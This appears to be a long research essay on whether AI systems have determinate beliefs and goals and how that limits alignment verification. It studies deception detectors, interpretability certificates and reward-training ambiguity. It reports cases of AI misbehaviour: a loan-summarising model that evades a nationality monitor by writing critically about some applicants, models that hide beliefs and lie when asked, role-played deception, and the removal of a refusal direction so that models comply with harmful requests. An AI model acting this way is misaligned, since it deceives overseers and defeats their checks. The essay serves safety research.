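| Condition | For a belief | For a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state marks mostly true claims as true, on subjects the model should know about | The state predicts what the model brings about, on tasks where its aim is not in dispute |
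| Coherence | It treats rewordings alike, and a claim and its negation as opposites | It ranks outcomes consistently, however we word them |
| Uniformity | One method reads it on every subject | One method reads it in every kind of task |
| Use | The model relies on it in choosing its output | Changing it changes the model's actions in the way the model's beliefs imply |

None of these conditions is enough alone. Researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, and on those a probe that tracks "true and easy to check online" would do nearly as well as one that tracks truth. Probes selected for accuracy alone also failed once the test sentences included negations. Coherence doesn't show that a probe tracks truth, because many other things are coherent, including what most Westerners believe. Use is hard to test without knowing the model's goals, since true beliefs help both honest and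 deceptive models.

Accuracy is the hardest condition to extend to goals. We can check "Paris is in France" against a map, but we have no list of a model's true goals to check against.

The use criterion carries over better from beliefs to goals. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If shifting its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood makes it recommend a newspaper instead, it was probably using that belief. Similarly, a direction that represents the goal of pleasing the user should make the assistant say "Sydney" to people who want agreement and "Canberra" to people who enjoy being corrected. If the direction made it say "Sydney" to everyone, it might be only a habit.

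Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement that depends on the available methods. A representation that looks scattered when studied with a simple probe might look uniform with a better tool. They allow that a model tracking truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them. Likewise, if researchers found no single state for pleasing users, that would not prove that the assistant doesn't aim to please.

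Goldstein and Levinstein think that instability may be the most serious threat to the claim that chatbots have beliefs and desires, because small changes in wording can change what a model does. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own desires, or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe. A good belief representation would help test whether the model has such a stable goal. If the assistant's internal state still marked "Canberra is the capital" as true while it wrote "Sydney", that would count against the view that the user's opinion had misled it.

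They find more striking evidence of goals in coding agents, which plan, test and revise their work over many steps. But they note that these agents get their objectives from users, start each session without memories, and have tendencies that come from several stages of training and may conflict. They expect that representationalists can settle whether models have beliefs and desires more easily than people who rely on behaviour can, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals.

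### What was the state selected for?

Even a state that met all four conditions could stand for more than one thing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, one family of theories ties a state's content, or what it represents, to its function. The function is usually what states of that type were selected for in the past. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, and similarly a state can have a content and be wrong. Some of these theories count learning as a kind of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training a network is also selection, because it keeps the weights that reduce error.

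Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, discusses the standard example. Something small, dark and moving activates a state in a frog's visual system, and the frog shoots out its tongue. A BB gun pellet can activate the state too, but the state doesn't represent pellets, because catching them never helped frogs survive. It could represent small dark moving things, flies, or food. Frogs caught flies by detecting small dark moving things, and got food by catching flies, so all three help explain why the state persisted.

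The philosopher Ruth Millikan asks what has to be true for a frog's tongue-snapping to succeed, which favours contents such as food. Karen Neander objects that this makes contents absurdly specific. On Millikan's view, a male hoverfly chasing a female would be misrepresenting her if a bat was about to eat her. Neander prefers "small dark moving thing", since a frog that snaps at a pellet isn't malfunctioning. But the pattern of light on the frog's retina triggers the snap even more directly, and hardly anyone thinks the frog represents that.

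Bergman concludes that there is no single right answer, and compares this indeterminacy to vagueness. Bergman thinks human beliefs and desires need not be indeterminate in this way, because their role in inference can make their contents determinate. The philosopher Frances Egan is less hopeful, and says in a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* that no existing theory based on information or selection picks out contents as precise as we usually assume.

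Training by reward creates the same ambiguity, though this application is original analysis. Suppose a model writes code, a grader approves it, and the training program records a high reward and adjusts the weights. The model pleased the grader by doing the task, and got the reward by pleasing the grader. If some state in the model helped cause this, training selected it for doing the task, for pleasing the grader and for getting high reward. If the three always occur together in training, the training record fits all of them equally well.

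Errors in training can help distinguish these possible goals. If the grader sometimes approved code that didn't work, and this strengthened the state, then getting the grader's approval explains the state's survival better than doing the task does. If a software fault sometimes recorded a high reward for code the grader had rejected, getting reward explains its survival better still. But the recorded reward always explains the adjustments to the network, so by this reasoning every model trained on rewards would have the goal of getting reward, whatever it did afterwards. That seems wrong for the CoinRun agents, which ran past the coin that would have earned the reward.

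### Identical weights, different histories

History might still decide between descriptions that the finished network leaves open. Here are two invented ways of arriving at the network with weights of 3 on approval and 1 on accuracy, using the same simple kind of training as before:

| | Network X | Network Y |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights (approval, accuracy) | 0, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Answers compared in training | Equally accurate, but one has more approval | Flattering and blunt |
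| Rewarded answer | The one with more approval | The flattering one |
| Final weights | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Simplest description of the change | Training added a desire for approval | Training added a desire for flattery |

A selection theorist could say that X wants approval, while Y wants flattery and also has an older preference for answers that are good on both counts. No experiment on the finished networks could support this distinction, because both give the same answer to every prompt and would change in the same way under the same further training.

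Philosophers discuss a more extreme case called Swampman, a physical duplicate of a human being that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* presents him as a problem for Millikan, Neander and others who hold that mental content depends on history. He has no history of selection, so on their theories his thoughts would be about nothing, even though he would react as a human does, for example by laughing when tickled. The AI equivalent would be a file of random numbers that happened to match a trained model's weights, and a developer would have to take that file exactly as seriously as the trained model.

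The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who accepts a historical theory can also recognise narrow content, which depends only on what is inside the system. Chalmers thinks narrow content may be enough for many purposes in interpretability. It would be enough to predict what X and Y will do. History is still useful as evidence, since nobody can test every prompt. A developer who learned that the grader had often approved broken code would have good reason to look for cheating that earlier tests had missed.

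### Doing without goals

If neither a network's structure nor its history identifies a goal, researchers could stop talking about goals. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994) explain in *What is folk psychology?* that eliminativists hold that beliefs and other such states belong to an everyday theory that is radically false, and therefore don't exist. This differs from saying that a system's goals are indeterminate. If there are no goals, "the assistant aims to please" and "the assistant aims to be accurate" are both false, like rival claims about which witch caused a storm.

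But a false theory can be about real things. Ramsey and colleagues point out that astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, which still exist. Chemists once thought that burning things released a substance called phlogiston, which does not exist. Ramsey and colleagues have no general rule for telling such cases apart and say it is a judgment call. The philosopher William Lycan would keep using "belief" for whatever inner state science eventually finds, even if it has few of the properties we expect. Ramsey and colleagues reply that by this standard we might as well say that phlogiston exists and is really oxygen.

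Chalmers would improve the everyday categories instead of giving up on representation. He thinks there are several notions close to belief, and that arguments over which of them is real belief are partly about words. Researchers could in principle predict everything a system does from its algorithm, but he argues that an explanation based only on the algorithm would be hard to understand, would leave out why the system acted, and might miss general patterns. He also thinks we can reasonably expect AI systems to follow some version of the rule that a system acts in ways it believes will get it what it wants.

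Better categories for the assistant might include how much accuracy it gives up for approval, which users it does this for, how far its answers depend on what it believes users enjoy hearing, and whether it still represents the true answer when it says "Sydney". Two assistants that both "aim to please" could differ on all of these, and a developer might have to correct them in different ways.

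## What can be verified about alignment if goals are indeterminate?

Alignment verification means gathering evidence that a system's goals or behaviour are what its developers intend. Before releasing the assistant that sometimes answers "Sydney", a developer may use it to learn what the assistant wants, how it will treat users unlike those in the tests, or how to stop it flattering people. If goals are indeterminate, nobody can give a complete list of what the assistant wants, but developers may still be able to predict its behaviour and change it.

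### Naming, predicting and removing a goal

Suppose two exact decompositions of the assistant into separate goals give different lists, and nothing about the network favours either. Then no test will show which list is right. The developer can still report whatever follows from both, such as how much accuracy the assistant gives up for a given gain in approval.

Predictions about a network's behavior avoid this indeterminacy, because exact decompositions of the network agree about what it does on every input. The difficulty with predictions is missing evidence. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers models that can detect signs of being tested. It proves that passing a finite set of tests shows only that such a model belongs to a class of models that behave well in those tests, and other members of the class may behave badly elsewhere. The tests can still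 reveal failures, and the proof doesn't cover evidence from inside the network. There is also a fact about which member of the class the developer has, since the members would behave differently.

Verifying a network's properties can also be difficult even with complete access to it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites proofs that checking simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, so no known method is practical in the worst case. For systems as flexible as a general-purpose computer, no method can determine in every case whether an alignment property holds for all inputs. The property still either holds or doesn't, so this too is a limit on what we can find out.

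When developers try to remove a goal, they can test what the edit does, but whether it removed only that goal may depend on the decomposition, as with deleting "approval" and deleting "flattery". Joshi and colleagues suggest that different tasks require researchers to identify a network's variables with different degrees of precision. A classifier that separates two kinds of activation works just as well after we rotate or stretch the axes. Steering may require only the right group of dimensions, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying each variable separately. If removing a goal is like editing knowledge, non-unique decompositions affect it most of these tasks. Developers can avoid part of the problem by specifying how the system should behave after the edit, including what should stay the same.

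### Why deception detectors are hard to test

Verifiers often need to identify a system's beliefs and goals even when they mainly want to predict its behaviour. A deception detector, for example, is supposed to warn developers when a model is trying to mislead them. To test one, researchers need correctly labelled examples of honest and deceptive behaviour, and Smith and colleagues argue that nobody has suitable ones. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system misleads someone to achieve something. An opossum that plays dead is probably acting on instinct, but a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. To tell these apart, researchers need to know what the deceiver believes and wants.

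Smith and colleagues describe a case in which a model summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal what it was doing, or may only have acquired a habit of writing critically about applicants of some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely but want more evidence.

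Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is being deceptive. In the MASK benchmark, a model is told that it is a secret service agent hiding an incident at a secure facility, and the President then asks whether everything is in order. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro said that it was, but wrote its answer like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and calm expression. Novelists who write lies for their characters aren't deceiving their readers, so the model may not have been deceiving anyone either. The same doubt applies to a widely used test in which a model plays a trading bot that trades on inside information and then has a chance to lie to its boss.

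A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different AI model, Smith and colleagues found it very hard to make Gemini admit that it wasn't. By contrast, Gemini nearly always dropped its MASK characters once they told it that it could stop role-playing. If Gemini had come to believe that it was Qwen, it wasn't lying when it said so.

In the loan case, the problem seems to be missing evidence. Researchers could, for instance, tell the model that the monitor is off and see whether it starts mentioning nationality. The role-play cases may be partly indeterminate. If Gemini never considered whether the President was real, there may be no fact about whether it meant to mislead him, but there would still be a fact about what it would do with real security logs and a real inspector.

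Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the labelling problem:

| Workaround | Why it might help | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Look for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intent | They are easier to produce than strategic deception | Researchers still have to know what the model believes |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | A model that writes out a plan to deceive leaves little doubt | This misses unwritten deception, and a detector may only learn to spot the wording |
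| Fine-tune a known belief into the model | Researchers would know the belief in advance | They have to check that it took hold, using the same uncertain methods |
| Study misbehaviour that arises by itself in realistic tasks | Actions can be better evidence of beliefs than words | There are more rival explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in these tasks |
| Train on simple deception and hope that the detector generalises | This has often worked in machine learning | Nobody can confirm it without labelled examples of strategic deception |

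They accept labels based on written reasoning for current models, and they are optimistic about studying agents that cheat on realistic tasks. Overall, they consider the workarounds valuable but probably insufficient.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) fine-tuned 13 models to hide something and kept only the responses in which the model's written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. One model, for example, reasons that its user is female, uses feminine endings when it translates the user's words into French, and then denies knowing the user's gender. Three detectors that read activations or output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that a prompt had asked for (0.5 is no better than guessing), but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the 13 fine-tuned models.

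A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected for beliefs that were visible there. Cooney and colleagues point out that this kind of test is somewhat circular. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says already detects a lie, so the test can include only lies that are detectable in at least one setting.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) establishes what a model believes by repeated questioning. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question in a neutral setting and keep it only if the model gives the same answer ten times out of ten. They then add a hint that makes the model switch, and they label the switched answer deceptive. This leaves the same doubt as the move from Canberra to Sydney. Ten identical answers are good evidence of what the model believed before the hint, but the hint may have changed that belief.

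Smith and colleagues also propose a test that needs no labels. Two equally capable models play a game that rewards lying, and only one gets the detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the games, the detector is useful, even if nobody can say which statements were lies. The detector might be relying on clues specific to that game, so researchers would have to test it on other games.

### How many experiments does a claim need?

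*Same behavior, different mechanism*, by He and colleagues, works out which claims about a network's internal workings experiments can establish, and how much experimentation they require. It defines a certificate as a rule for when to stop an experiment and assert a claim. If the claim is false, the probability of asserting it must be at most α, however long the experiment runs.

The cost depends on a quantity called D*, the information distance between the network and the nearest network for which the claim would be false:

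D* = max over w of min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ KL(Pₐ ‖ P′ₐ)

Here a stands for a type of experiment and wₐ for the share of trials given to it. Pₐ gives the probabilities of the possible results for the real network, and P′ₐ gives them for a rival network θ′ that would make the claim false. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how strongly a result favours the real network over the rival, on average. So D* is the average evidence per trial against the rival that is hardest to rule out, when the experimenter uses the best mix of experiments.

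He and colleagues prove that experiments can certify a claim only if D* is greater than zero. A certificate that is sure to assert the claim then needs, on average, at least

log(1/α) / D*

interventions. Suppose the claim is that a certain set of attention heads carries the answer more than 90% of the time, and the true figure is 94%. The hardest rival to rule out has a figure of exactly 90%, so with natural logarithms

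D* = 0.94 log(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 log(0.06/0.10) ≈ 0.01

At a 5% error rate, log(1/α) is log 20, or about 3, so the minimum is 3/0.01, or about 300 interventions. If the true figure were 91%, D* would be about 0.0006 and the minimum would be about 5,200.

If the distance D* is zero, more data of the same kind will never help. In one example, two small networks give the same outputs with the same probabilities at a certain delay, although one has feedback loops and the other is a simple chain. Setting the input and reading the output at that delay therefore can't distinguish them. But recording a single unit inside the network gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right one after about 17 trials. So D* may be zero only because the experiments are too limited.

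### 220 certified claims

He and colleagues then tested claims about seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The three simple tasks were working out who receives a gift, naming a country's capital, and answering multiple-choice questions. Each claim was that at most k attention heads suffice at a threshold τ. To test a set of heads, the researchers swapped the heads' activations between prompts with different right answers, a method called interchange intervention. The set suffices if the fraction of swaps that make the model prefer the other prompt's answer is above τ.

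Before the first live intervention, they registered the candidate sets, the thresholds and the number of interventions they expected to need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each, and 89% of these counts fell within the registered range. In a separate test on GPT-2 models, they followed the usual practice of estimating success rates from a batch of prompts and basing the claim on the estimate. With 100 prompts, this produced claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time. Their certificates contained no such claim in 3,600 audits.

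It takes far more work to show that no smaller set of heads would work, because every smaller set has to fail. Ruling out all pairs of heads took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions per model. These tests showed that naming capitals takes exactly two heads in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and exactly three in the Qwen models with 0.5 and 3 billion, although all three models answer almost perfectly.

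The researchers also certified a claim about safety training, that removing some direction from a model's activations makes it refuse fewer than 10% of harmful requests. Certifying this in five models took 120 to 200 live queries. With the direction removed, the models refused at most 1.4% of 572 harmful requests, compared with 65% to 91% before. Adding such a direction made them refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests.

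### What a certificate leaves open

All these claims specify the type of component, the candidates and the threshold in advance, so certifying them doesn't favor one decomposition over another. Two different sets of three heads may each suffice, which is compatible with any number of ways to describe the same activations as features. In the network that weighed approval against accuracy, a developer could certify both the result of deleting "approval" and the result of deleting "flattery".

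Claiming that approval, and not flattery, is one of the network's separate goals would be different. (He and colleagues don't discuss goals, so this application is original analysis.) If we treat the two exact descriptions as rival hypotheses, they predict the same result for every possible experiment, and the distance between them is zero. Recording more units helped with the two small networks, but it would not help here.

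Certificates also apply only to the kind of prompt the researchers sampled, and ruling out rare behaviour takes many samples. Suppose a developer wants to certify that a model falsifies reports in fewer than one conversation in 10,000. Even if the model never does it, D* is only about 0.0001, so the developer needs about 30,000 conversations. These conversations must also resemble real ones closely enough that the model behaves the same way in both.

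### Claims that hold on every decomposition

One response to indeterminacy is to assert only what is true on every admissible decomposition. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) suggests something similar for reward functions. Developers would work out the whole set of reward functions that fit a model's behaviour, rather than choosing one, and use the set to bound the probability of harmful actions in new conditions. If every reward function in the set implied that the model would be honest when nobody was checking, developers wouldn't need to know which one was right.

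These claims are safe, but they may be too weak to be useful. A set of reward functions that fit past behaviour can easily include some under which the model would falsify reports. The developer then needs more evidence to shrink the set.

Auditors also have to state their assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions its causal conclusions depend on. They want researchers to list these assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. Auditors who report a goal should therefore list their choice of decomposition among their assumptions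 and state whether the conclusion would hold under a different choice.

### Should predictions replace goals?

Some alignment researchers would rather not say that an AI system has an objective at all. They argue that a notion of an objective is useful only if we have good reason to think future systems will have objectives in that sense, and if knowing a system's objective helps us predict what it will do in new situations. The reward used in training meets only the first condition. Every system trained by reward has one, but the CoinRun agents ran past the coin that would have earned it. A goal inferred from behaviour in training also fails the second condition, because many goals fit that behaviour but predict different behaviour in new situations. If a network contained an explicit measure of success and searched for plans that scored well on it, knowing that measure would be very helpful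 for predicting what the network would do, but these researchers see no strong reason to expect future systems to contain one.

They recommend stating predictions directly, with reasons. A developer might write that the assistant agreed with confident users in training and will also agree with a confident doctor who is wrong about a dose, because the user's opinion reaches the answer through the same attention heads in both cases. Someone can test both the prediction and the reason.

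Critics object that this argument would also stop us from saying that people have goals, although we predict people very well that way. Defenders reply that, unlike with AI systems, we have long experience of people and can imagine ourselves in their place. Critics respond that if intelligent aliens had landed yesterday, it would seem natural to ask what they want. Defenders would still avoid the question at first. They might expect the aliens to keep doing whatever they had been doing, which is close to attributing a goal, but they would be much less confident about it.

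The defenders are right to verify predictions, because a prediction can come true or fail even if the goal behind it is indeterminate. But attributing a goal is still useful, because it can generate many predictions at once. Saying that a system "aims to please" lets us predict how it will respond to doctors, poets and children, whereas a list of its past answers predicts nothing until someone generalises from it. A developer can use the goal to decide what to test without assuming that it is the only correct description of the system.

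A similar debate concerns how to judge interpretability methods. Nanda and colleagues propose judging them by their performance on practical test tasks, instead of by whether they reveal a network's true structure. Joshi and colleagues reply that we can draw conclusions about other situations from success on a test task only if that success rules out internal explanations that would pass the test and fail later.

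Researchers have started testing for deception in this more behavioural way. *AgentDecept* (2026) compares what an agent reports to its user with a record of what it did, without judging the agent's intent. It counts false statements, evasive wording and omissions. An omission counts only if the agent already knew the fact, so the benchmark still has to attribute some beliefs to the agent. It infers these from timing. For example, an agent that runs code can't know the result until the next turn.

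*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) predicts deceptive behaviour from a model's activations before the model has selected an action. It treats these signals as predictors of behaviour, not as direct evidence of intent. Steering the activations when the detector warned of deception made the model honest more often, although steering too strongly caused more invalid runs. The evidence comes from one model family.

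### Independent methods and easier networks

In Mahale's experiment, 73.2% of the pairs of circuit analyses gave different statements, so auditors could require several methods to agree before they accept a claim. This helps only if the methods don't share a source of error. In the experiment by Cooney and colleagues, for example, the judge that read the models' reasoning agreed with the labels partly because the labels also depended on that reasoning. Agreement between methods, even independent ones, is a reason to choose one exact decomposition over another only if it reflects something about the network. If every method selects for sparse features, they may all yield "approval" because it is the sparser description.

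Developers could also try to build networks that are easier to interpret. Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from pairs of texts that differ in some respects. A theorem guarantees that the autoencoders recover the properties that vary, provided the pairs are varied enough. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method can't separate them.

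The same idea might apply to training the assistant itself, though this has not been tested. Developers could include many conversations in which accuracy and approval vary independently. The network would then be more likely to compute the two separately, and researchers would have a better chance of telling them apart. The network might still mix them, however. Nobody can list in advance every goal a system might develop, so the method could also miss the goals that developers most need to find.

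### Does indeterminacy matter for safety?

One argument that indeterminacy hardly matters is that AI systems do harm through their actions. Two exact descriptions of a network imply the same actions and the same result for every edit, so a developer's choice between them harms nobody. The real dangers, such as a falsified report in an untested situation, come from missing evidence. Cooney and colleagues describe a similar "weak hope" for lie detectors, that a detector is worth having if it helps to catch bad behaviour, whatever the model believes. They add that a model could probably have a harmful goal without being aware enough of it to report it honestly, so auditors have to look for undesired goals directly in any case. In the refusal experiment, researchers found a way to turn refusals on and off without establishing whether the models wanted to be harmless.

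Developers can't test every situation, and the most dangerous ones may first arise when it is too late to respond. They have to extrapolate, and they often do so by attributing beliefs and goals to the model. One harmful action might be a mistake that won't recur, but evidence of a harmful goal behind it would suggest that more will follow. Cooney and colleagues describe a "strong hope" of supporting claims such as that, with a probability of at least 95%, a model does not believe it has a certain goal. If there is no fact about the goal, the 95% isn't the probability of anything, and no experiment can repair the safety argument that depends on it.

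Developers could try to restate the argument in terms of what the model would do in the dangerous situation. This works if the model already has a settled disposition, but a system that reflects on its own goals may not have one. Like the AI that had to decide which kind of water it valued, it might reach different conclusions depending on what it happened to read first. An auditor could run the reflection many times, with the arguments in different orders, and count how often it ends badly. If one run in twenty ended badly, the system would be too dangerous to release, even if it had no bad goal at the time of the audit.
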